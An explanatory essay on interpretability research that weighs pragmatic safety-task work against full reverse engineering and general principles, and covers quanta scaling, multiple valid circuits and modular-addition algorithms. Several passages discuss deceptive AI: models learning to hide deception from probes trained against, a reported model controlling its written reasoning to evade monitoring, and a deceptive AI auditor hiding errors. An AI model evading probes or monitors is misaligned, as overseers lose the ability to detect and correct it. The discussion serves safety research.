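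*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more sceptical about foundational work. One hope it rejects is that interpretability will uncover principles, similar to scientific laws, of how AI systems change with scale. It objects that researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour afterwards and had rarely used it to predict anything. Some laws of training now carry over to new models, but they reveal little about what a model has learned, so the objection still has force.

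### Whether partial understanding is enough

Hardly anyone in this debate claims that near-complete understanding is close. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it might not be possible, but he thinks the potential benefits justify trying. Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Google DeepMind's team says that larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pick up concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, so those errors are not just noise.

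A commenter on Gao's post replies that people should call research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. On this view, someone can accept everything the team reports about the present state of the field and still want to continue the research.

The claim that partial understanding already helps is harder to assess. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that it can. The difficulty is that a partial explanation may cover the wrong part, as sceptics argued to Nanda in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Researchers can score an explanation of a whole model by how much of the model's performance it preserves:

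share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's loss, Lₑ is the loss when the explanation replaces the model, and L₀ is the loss of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Suppose L₀ is 7.0, a new model has a loss of 2.0, and its weaker predecessor had a loss of 2.1. An explanation that covers only what the predecessor could already do scores (7.0 − 2.1)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 98%. It leaves out everything that makes the new model more capable, which may include whatever makes it dangerous. One sceptic estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below about 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, and put the necessary score at roughly 99%.

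One speaker in the dialogue replied that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from the better model being slightly better everywhere. The speaker thought researchers could study those places directly, but was pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, which would need something like 99.9% coverage.

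Partial understanding can help people who have some idea where to look, but it can't show that there is nothing left to find. Google DeepMind's team accepts this limit. The team thinks models have some clear structure that drives their main behaviours and a long tail of messier rules of thumb, and is willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects.

### Whether task metrics crowd out understanding

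After learning little from better SAE reconstruction scores, the team thinks that even ambitious reverse engineering should prove itself by results on tasks.

Drori's misleading circuits support the pragmatic approach's distrust of the field's own measures, since the circuits scored well on two of them, size and accuracy. However, Drori discovered the problem by giving the pruning algorithm a nonsense task and by testing circuits on new sentences, neither of which had anything to do with safety. Researchers need some way to find out that they are wrong, but it doesn't have to be a safety task.

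In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh accepts that feedback is useful but worries about which projects it favours. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they improved a chosen number, such as a rate of deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both. But working with activations takes extra effort, and the results have to compete with easier methods, such as changing the prompt. Projects that lose this competition end even if they taught people something, until eventually an improved number is the only progress that anyone can recognise.

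Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Anthropic trained Claude to translate activations into readable text. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the translator might describe things the activation doesn't contain. An auditor might therefore read that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. This is a good reason not to trust such translations without other evidence. But it doesn't show researchers falling into the trap, because Yogesh doesn't identify any better explanation that they abandoned to improve a number.

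Google DeepMind had already answered part of this charge by pointing out that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction. For example, researchers can delete the refusal direction and see whether the model complies, or design inputs that should fool the model if their explanation is right. Marks and colleagues ran a larger test, in which researchers had to find a goal hidden in a model. The DeepMind team likes this test but admits that the researchers had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of them could succeed through clever text searches.

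The prediction can also come at the end of a project. In a study of why models make up facts, researchers noticed SAE features that seemed to be active only when a model knew something about the person or thing in question. They had no task for the features yet. Steering with such features later made models invent answers where they would otherwise have said they didn't know, or claim not to know simple facts.

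These examples answer much of Yogesh's objection, since such predictions test understanding and nobody can pass the test just by using a simpler method. But the team also wants the understanding to serve a safety goal and wants researchers to find a test within weeks, so it would usually drop an idea that needed three years to produce its first prediction. By contrast, general theorists predict that sharpness settles near 2/η, which anyone can check, but the connection to safety is remote.

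### Breakthroughs and incremental progress

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post, whom others call Richard, argued against choosing research by its expected impact. He thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have described the benefits of the greatest ones beforehand. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

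Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. Someone who agreed with him didn't expect anything to "solve" AI safety, but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. Rohin added that much current work could be what prevents a catastrophe, though perhaps not in a way that people could confirm in advance. Richard explained that he was objecting to engineering where he wanted science, by which he meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know had worked before they had to rely on it. Rohin pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

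People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, so appealing to their example leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Rohin's reply is also incomplete, because even if most advances are incremental, a few discoveries could account for a large share of the total benefit. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges in its appendix that basic science may work this way and that its own short deadlines may sacrifice some breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this concern.

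*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to Nanda at a workshop, describes how Galileo used the telescope both for practical work and to satisfy his curiosity. In 1609 he improved the telescope and showed the Venetian senators that they could see ships through it long before the ships were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is, because people can now take apart a second kind of intelligence.

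A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, because he hoped his observations would bear on the great debates of his time. Bau agreed, adding that Copernicus had proposed decades earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling. The corrected story partly supports both sides. Galileo had a definite question that observation could help answer, which is close to what Google DeepMind's team asks of exploratory projects. But he had no practical goal for his astronomy, and a rule requiring one might have limited him to using the telescope to watch ships.

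Nobody in this exchange shows how much curiosity-driven work there should be. The team suspects there is too much because researchers find it appealing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* suggests that pragmatists are a minority of the field, but that may be the right proportion.

### Signals that models learn to hide

Another objection to the pragmatic approach, which a commenter on Gao's post makes, is that its usefulness may have a ceiling. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Suppose a probe gives a score p(h) that is high when a model's activations h indicate deception. Developers could add the score to the quantity that training minimises:

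L = L_task + μp(h)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss and μ sets how much the probe's score matters. Training can lower p(h) either by making the model less deceptive or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. Both lower the loss equally, but in the second case developers lose their warning while the model remains deceptive.

The commenter thinks developers can slow this down, for instance by using the signal to choose between methods without training on it directly. Repeated selection would still favour models that happened to escape the probe, though more weakly. The commenter expects ambitious interpretability to have more potential, because people who understood what had gone wrong could correct the underlying cause, and because a fuller account of a model might be harder to evade. Both advantages are plausible, but nobody has demonstrated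 them. Any measure of a model's internals, including one derived from a complete circuit, can become a training target.

A related worry is that methods that work on current models may not work on future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by starting a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting the model continue. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects this to work less well on smarter models that check for this technique, and suggests testing such methods on models deliberately trained to expect them. A co-author of the post agreed that such models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial models would lead to findings that carry over.

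For reasoning models, the simplest method is often to read the reasoning they write before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this method was less reliable for Astra than for the previous model. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

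This is evidence against relying on the simplest method, but it doesn't confirm the whole ceiling argument, because OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to training against a monitor. A model's design could also make its reasoning harder to read. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy and extend the looped architecture used in Astra until models reasoned in steps that people couldn't follow at all.

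Google DeepMind's rule tells researchers to start with simple methods and move on when those fail. But researchers have to notice the failure, and a monitor can find nothing either because the model is harmless or because it has hidden the evidence. They also need another method to try. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words, but finds the problem hard to study productively while nobody knows what those models will look like. Work on general principles may be most useful here, if it can produce methods before the models are built.

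### Whether circuits are the wrong level

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Google DeepMind's team, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reverse engineering starts at the wrong level. Because large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections, they think AI researchers should begin with patterns across many neurons. Meteorologists likewise don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior very little.

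They also doubt that a useful explanation could be short. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could replace them, engineers presumably would not have needed such a large model. A summary can describe the main patterns but omits the unusual cases, where they think the risks often arise.

Their last argument is that the field has a poor track record, with returns that Hendrycks and Hiscott call "roughly nonexistent". One method is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, but a 2020 study found that its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and its account became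 less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

This overstates the record. Potts lists several improvements that came out of interpretability. For example, the discovery of register tokens led to better image models, and studying causes inside language models led to better ways of steering them. Highlighting parts of an image isn't reverse engineering, so its failure is weak evidence about circuits. The Chinchilla case is more damaging because it was a real attempt to explain a mechanism in a large model.

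The argument about length is weaker than it seems, because few people expect to fit a model into a paragraph, and an explanation can be useful as a reference work even if nobody reads all of it. The argument about unusual cases applies just as much to Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. A pattern that holds across many neurons and inputs also leaves out exceptions, so moving to a higher level doesn't remove the danger if it lies in those exceptions.

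There is also some evidence that small parts of models have meaningful functions. The 2023 dialogue cites induction heads as a sign that models contain "real, underlying structure". But the speakers guessed that replacing such a head with code that only copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token would recover 10–20% of what the head contributes. If so, the simplest description of an induction head leaves out most of what it does.

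Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather is a better argument for general principles than against explanation. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because physicists found equations that relate pressure, temperature and wind. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for "generalizable rules" at the level where most things stay constant. Nobody yet has such rules for what goes on inside a language model, and the methods of representation engineering can work without them.

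### Where the next researcher should go

The two sides agree more on what the whole field should do than on what individual researchers should do next. Google DeepMind's team wants some of the field to pursue curiosity-driven science. The commenter who described the ceiling thinks pragmatic interpretability is great but doesn't want everyone to switch to it. Bau would like people to continue the practical work and sometimes consider more fundamental questions. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott would allow some research on mechanisms, though they want to reduce its funding and plan as if it will fail. Yogesh comes closest to rejecting a mixture, but mainly wants each project to commit to either understanding a model or improving a metric.

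The two sides mainly disagree about which kind of work the next researcher should join. Google DeepMind's team thinks this person should usually choose a safety task. Its critics worry that if enough people follow this advice, nobody will be left to develop the methods that future models require. The answer depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work. The team believes that most of the field favours curiosity-driven science, but finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether full reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

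## Whether a catalogue of mechanisms can be completed

The number of people who should work on full reverse engineering depends partly on whether they could finish. A large model may contain too many mechanisms to list. Even if it doesn't, two teams might produce different lists for the same network and have no way to choose between them. Some parts of the network might also have no description that a person could follow.

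### The long tail of rare skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta, and one might retrieve a single fact or carry out a single algorithm. If the conjecture is right, they write, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta".

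Suppose someone ranks the quanta by how often they help with a prediction. The theory assumes that the frequency of the k-th quantum falls as a power of its rank:

p_k = k^(−(1+a)) / ζ(1+a)

The exponent a is a positive number, and ζ(1+a) is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. A catalogue of the n most common quanta misses a share of uses equal to the sum of all the later frequencies, which is roughly

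M(n) ≈ n^(−a) / (a · ζ(1+a))

When a is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the missed share is roughly n^(−a). The two exponents in this table are only illustrations:

| Entries in the catalogue | Share of uses missed if a = 0.1 | Share of uses missed if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 24% | 0.00006% |
| 1 billion | 12% | 0.00000006% |

With a = 0.1, halving the missed share takes about a thousand times as many entries, because 1,024^0.1 = 2. With a = 1, it takes only twice as many. So enumeration could be fairly routine or nearly hopeless, depending on the value of a.

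Michaud and colleagues estimate that number from scaling laws. They assume that a network learns the most common quanta first, that each quantum takes up the same number of weights, and that each lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the network uses it. A network with N weights then has a number of quanta proportional to N, and its loss falls towards a floor as N^(−a). The missed share therefore falls with the number of entries at the same exponent, a. For the Pythia family of open language models, they measured an exponent of 0.083, after leaving out the largest of seven models because it didn't fit the trend. On this theory, halving the missed share would take about 4,200 times as many entries.

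The theory works well on a toy problem that its inventors designed to fit it. A small network received 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks, and had to determine whether three particular bits added up to an odd number. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Networks failed at each subtask below an approximate size and succeeded above it, although the average loss fell smoothly.

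The results were less clear on real text, where the Pythia models' loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size but on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. They concede that it might be simpler to assume that models learn gradually, and they say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient for each, meaning the direction the weights would have to move to improve that prediction. Then they grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that predicting them relies on the same parts of the model. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numerical sequence.

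Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about 1.24, while the scaling law implies 1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they treat the two as compatible. But that uncertainty makes a large difference to how many entries a catalogue would need. An exponent of 1.24 means a = 0.24, and halving the missed share would take 18 times as many entries. If a is 0.44, it would take about five times as many, and if a is 0.04, more than 30 million times as many.

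### What later work changed

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts accurately how loss falls with the number of weights, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues had assumed that the time it takes to learn a skill depends only on how rare the skill is. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, replace this with

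T ∝ κ / p

where T is the time to learn a skill, p is how often the data require it, and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. In their example, a network that has to compute x⁸ may find it much easier to learn squaring first and then apply it three times.

This could make a catalogue easier to write, since later entries would build on earlier ones, but it doesn't remove the long tail of rarely used skills. Minniti and colleagues expect a few widely used routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, to support a rapidly growing number of specialised skills, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop. Each specialised skill is rarely useful, and the same power law follows if the number of skills grows and their use declines at suitably matched rates.

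In one of their experiments, the catalogue's entries also depended on the training data. A network had to learn simple functions and composite functions that can be built from them. When the composite functions were only 1.1 times as common as the simple ones, the network learned the simple ones first, which suggests that it reused them to build the composite ones. When the composite functions were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently directly. The functions were the same in both cases, so knowing what a network can do isn't enough to determine which mechanisms it contains.

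The list of mechanisms in any given model is finite. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta picture to derive a scaling law in which the number of skills depends on both the number of weights and the amount of distinct text. Training repeatedly on the same text adds no new rare skills, so a huge model trained on little data would have a shorter list than its size suggests.

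But scaling laws may have a different cause. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of a language model's loss to interference between features in superposition, which is inversely proportional to the model's width, and another part to errors that layers reduce by averaging. If this explanation is right, a wider model could improve just by representing the same features with less overlap, and we could infer little from the exponent of 0.083 about how many mechanisms there are to list.

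### What existing catalogues cover

A catalogue could leave out nearly all of a model's concepts and still cover most of what the model does on ordinary text. The 30 million features Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, would be about 3% of the total if Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right. But if a = 0.1 and those features were the most common of exactly a billion, they would account for about 94% of all uses.

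The remaining 6% would still matter, because a model uses many features at once. Suppose a prediction depends on 100 features, and each has an independent 6% chance of being absent from the catalogue. The chance that all 100 are present is 0.94^100, or about one in 500. So a researcher might recognise most of the features behind almost any output but hardly ever all of them. These calculations assume that features are quanta and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the most common ones first, and either assumption could be wrong.

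Google DeepMind observed that larger SAEs find concepts in the errors of smaller ones, as we would expect if there were a long tail of concepts. The harmful-intent probes lost accuracy on SAE reconstructions, which suggests that the errors also contain useful information.

In the newest figures, only 0.4% of the weights sampled from an ordinary pretrained model passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights. That is a harder standard than recognising a feature, but by this measure researchers have barely started on ordinary models.

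Attribution graphs are harder to turn into a coverage figure, because each describes a single prompt. A researcher could produce good graphs for a hundred prompts and find the same common mechanisms in most of them. Under the power law with a = 0.1, the most common quantum would account for about 9% of all uses. A high success rate on typical prompts would therefore show that researchers can explain common behaviour, but not how much of the tail they had found.

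### Several explanations for one network

A catalogue also needs a rule for deciding what belongs in it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one candidate explanation passes the usual tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one input is true.

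One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

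One neuron can fit two labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where each input is 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The description "this neuron adds its inputs" covers both. So some of the 45,543 explanations may conflict only because the researchers had to describe every activation as true or false, though that doesn't explain why there are 85 circuits.

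In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. One way to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accept either. To test an algorithm, researchers replace one of its intermediate values with the value it would have on a different input, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the two outputs. The algorithm gets a perfect score if the outputs agree for every such change. Méloux and colleagues tested only these two algorithms, and both got perfect scores. In total, they found 159 different ways to match the two algorithms to the network's activations.

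As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose, at least up to four. They had expected this, because a network doing more tasks should have less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models do a vast number of tasks at once, so they may allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. However, the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They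 accept that toy networks may differ from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show that it does.

How much this matters depends on what people use the catalogue for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to steer a model can choose between explanations in the same way. But two explanations of a network may make the same predictions on every test so far and different ones on the next. Drori's circuits for choosing pronouns began to make different predictions when the two people in a sentence had the same gender.

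Some of the surplus may also reflect real redundancy in the network. If 85 circuits can each do the job alone, a complete account should mention that. Researchers could learn more by removing parts adversarially, as critics of Drori's pruning method suggested, because this shows which circuits the network depends on when it runs normally. Méloux and colleagues similarly want researchers to justify causally whatever they leave out of an explanation.

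The problem is most serious for people who want to prove that something is absent. An auditor might have an explanation that passes every test and contains no deceptive mechanism. If another explanation passes the same tests and does contain one, the auditor has little evidence that the network lacks one.

### Whether people can understand the parts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think that a network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs over the things its activations represent. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's. Their view doesn't contradict the XOR results, since a unique true explanation may exist even if current tests can't identify it.

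Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on its purpose. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision. Making crude changes to a model's behaviour requires less precision than guaranteeing its safety. On this view, nobody can call a catalogue complete without specifying how precise it has to be.

But people might not be able to understand even the right account of a network. Some concepts that a machine uses but people don't understand may only need a good explanation or a new word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, meaning those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, researchers could locate a part, measure all its effects and still be unable to write a catalogue entry that people would understand.

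Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time and help from good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Both forms are limited to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that interpretability is intractable if the principle is false, but give no argument that it is true.

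Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above a certain level can likewise understand any other. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. A person could do all the arithmetic in a small language model by hand and learn nothing about why the model produced a particular word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that compressing a file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand its contents. So a theory of universal understanding would need something that the theory of universal computation doesn't provide.

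A catalogue of mechanisms may have to be long even if every entry is easy to understand. If a model has memorised a million random ten-digit telephone numbers, each takes about 33 bits to write down, and no rule will shorten the list.

It is hard to know what would count as evidence against the principle. Most weights failed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test even in the best model. Those weights may do something that people can't understand, but it may also be that single weights are the wrong unit, or that the language model that wrote the rules was not good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about SAEs, which work only if their assumptions about features are right. When an SAE produces an incomprehensible feature, the cause could be either those assumptions or the model itself.

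"Intractable" is also too strong a word for some interpretability work. The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests didn't need to understand the rest of its concepts. Even if a model used mathematics that people couldn't follow, an auditor could still catch an ordinary lie, as long as the lie itself was in terms people understood. But even the weak principle isn't enough for a complete catalogue, because it allows some important behaviour to remain incomprehensible.

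### Cheaper labour and the cost of checking

A catalogue with millions of entries is too much work for people alone. At one minute per feature, one person would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, to get through Anthropic's 30 million features. Amodei's billion concepts would take more than 8,000 years. AI systems could plausibly do this work, but under a power law even very cheap labour may not help much. If each entry cost a thousandth as much, the same budget would pay for a thousand times as many, which would halve the missed share if a = 0.1 and cut it to about a fifth if a = 0.24.

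Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had already automated the writing and testing of their rules, but most weights still failed. They needed a better way to divide the model or a better system for describing its parts. More capable AI might help with both.

Explanations become harder to check as the search for them improves. In the XOR network, tens of thousands of explanations pass the tests, so an automated researcher that stopped at the first one could return any of them. Drori's pruning algorithm found a neat circuit for a nonsense task because he had set it to look for one. An AI system that can try millions of explanations will find more bad ones that happen to pass, so its explanations need to be checked with tests it didn't use during the search.

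People could check a random sample of entries, but this would only estimate the average error rate. If they checked 3,000 entries and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, which in a catalogue of 30 million entries still allows up to 30,000 wrong ones. If a deceptive AI system wrote the catalogue, it would also have a reason to put its mistakes in important entries. This is a version of Olah's worry about trusting an AI auditor.

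Researchers could test the whole catalogue without reading it by running it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might eventually translate quanta into something like computer code and execute that instead of the network. Minniti and colleagues have built a small version of this. They trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, recovered candidate quanta from copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and assembled them into a more readable model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour.

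"Much" is a reasonable result for a first attempt, and researchers could measure improvement by how closely the replacement matches the original. This test would be least sensitive to rare mechanisms. Suppose a catalogue omits a mechanism that a language model uses once in a billion tokens, and the omission adds 10 bits to the loss each time. The average loss would rise by 0.00000001 bits per token, too little to notice.

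## Whether the same mechanisms recur in different models

A complete catalogue of one model's mechanisms would stay useful only if the next model contained many of the same ones. General principles also depend on recurrence, because they have to describe something that many networks share. Olah and colleagues allowed for a middle case between strong universality and none, in which some lessons transfer between models and others don't.

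If mechanisms don't recur, automated tools would still reduce the work of studying each new model from scratch. Trott considers this objection to his work on generalisation and replies that people would still need a theory to make sense of so many results.

### One training method, many possible circuits

Some sceptics think that people expect mechanisms to recur mainly because the models share the label "deep learning". Nearly all of today's models do share a training method, gradient descent, but this simple method can produce complicated networks. It keeps whatever lowers the error, and two networks might lower it equally well with unrelated circuits.

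The sceptics also appeal to the mathematics of circuits. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that small circuits can't solve certain problems, but they have proved very little about circuits in general. To the sceptics, this makes a theory of every circuit that training might produce look hopeless. They would rather study particular models that do things nobody could have programmed by hand, and look for the parts responsible for planning or inference.

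Defenders of recurrence reply that models share similar data as well as a training method, and that similar problems may favour similar solutions, as they do in evolution. Squid and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and biologists can study such patterns without a theory of every possible animal. This reply also weakens the argument from complexity theory, which concerns all possible circuits. Interpretability researchers only need to understand the circuits that training produces on real data, which may be a small and fairly orderly subset.

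Researchers can test whether mechanisms recur by training many networks on the same task and comparing what they learn. One of the tasks they have studied most thoroughly in this way is a form of addition.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus p. On a clock p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. A network trained on this task receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn from examples how the numbers relate.

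Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse engineered a small transformer that had learned to do this. It represents each number a as a point on a circle:

a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle once, as on a clock face. If k is 5, each step covers five times the angle, so the numbers go around five times.

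To add a and b, the network adds their angles, using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The circle takes care of the remainder. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where the 1 is. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

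score(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

The right answer scores 1, because a + b − c is then either zero or a whole number of turns.

With only one circle, the right answer scores barely higher than the best wrong answer. Suppose p is 59 and the frequency k is 17. An answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. A little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. If the network adds up scores from several circles, a wrong answer is unlikely to score high on all of them. On circles with frequencies 3 and 44, the same wrong answer scores −0.62 and 0.19, so its total over the three circles is 0.56, while the right answer's is 3. No wrong answer has a total above 1.94. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

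In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that computes the answer using trigonometry. A single network may therefore rely on different mechanisms at different stages of training, so anyone comparing two networks has to choose which stage of training to compare.

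### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network seemed to change the algorithm. They called the procedure described above the "clock". The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, such as cos wa · cos wb. Ordinary layers of neurons mainly add their inputs, so they are badly suited to multiplying. Attention can multiply because the input determines how strongly a head copies each token.

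Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a transformer whose attention stayed constant, so that it could no longer multiply in this way. It still learned to add perfectly, by a procedure they called the pizza. The numbers are on a circle as before, but the network takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket is a point at half the angle the network needs. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. In the clock example, half of 390° is 195°, but the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°. Doubling either angle gives 1 o'clock, since twice 195° is 390° and twice 15° is 30°, which are the same position on the clock.

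A network can double an angle approximately by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative totals with zero can do this easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting score is

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

This score is the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor, which causes problems when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. The pairs sum to 8 and 10, but a network that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish them. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite and have very weak scores.

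The constant-attention network's outputs fitted this account. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, so some circles compensated for the weaknesses of others. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles.

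Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher amounts of attention. Many networks learned neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for others to analyse.

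This result counted against universality, because the networks seemed to learn different mechanisms even though the task was very simple and they all saw the same kind of data. If that happens with addition, a language model might well contain several unrelated circuits for each of its skills.

### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to split one large remainder problem into several small ones.

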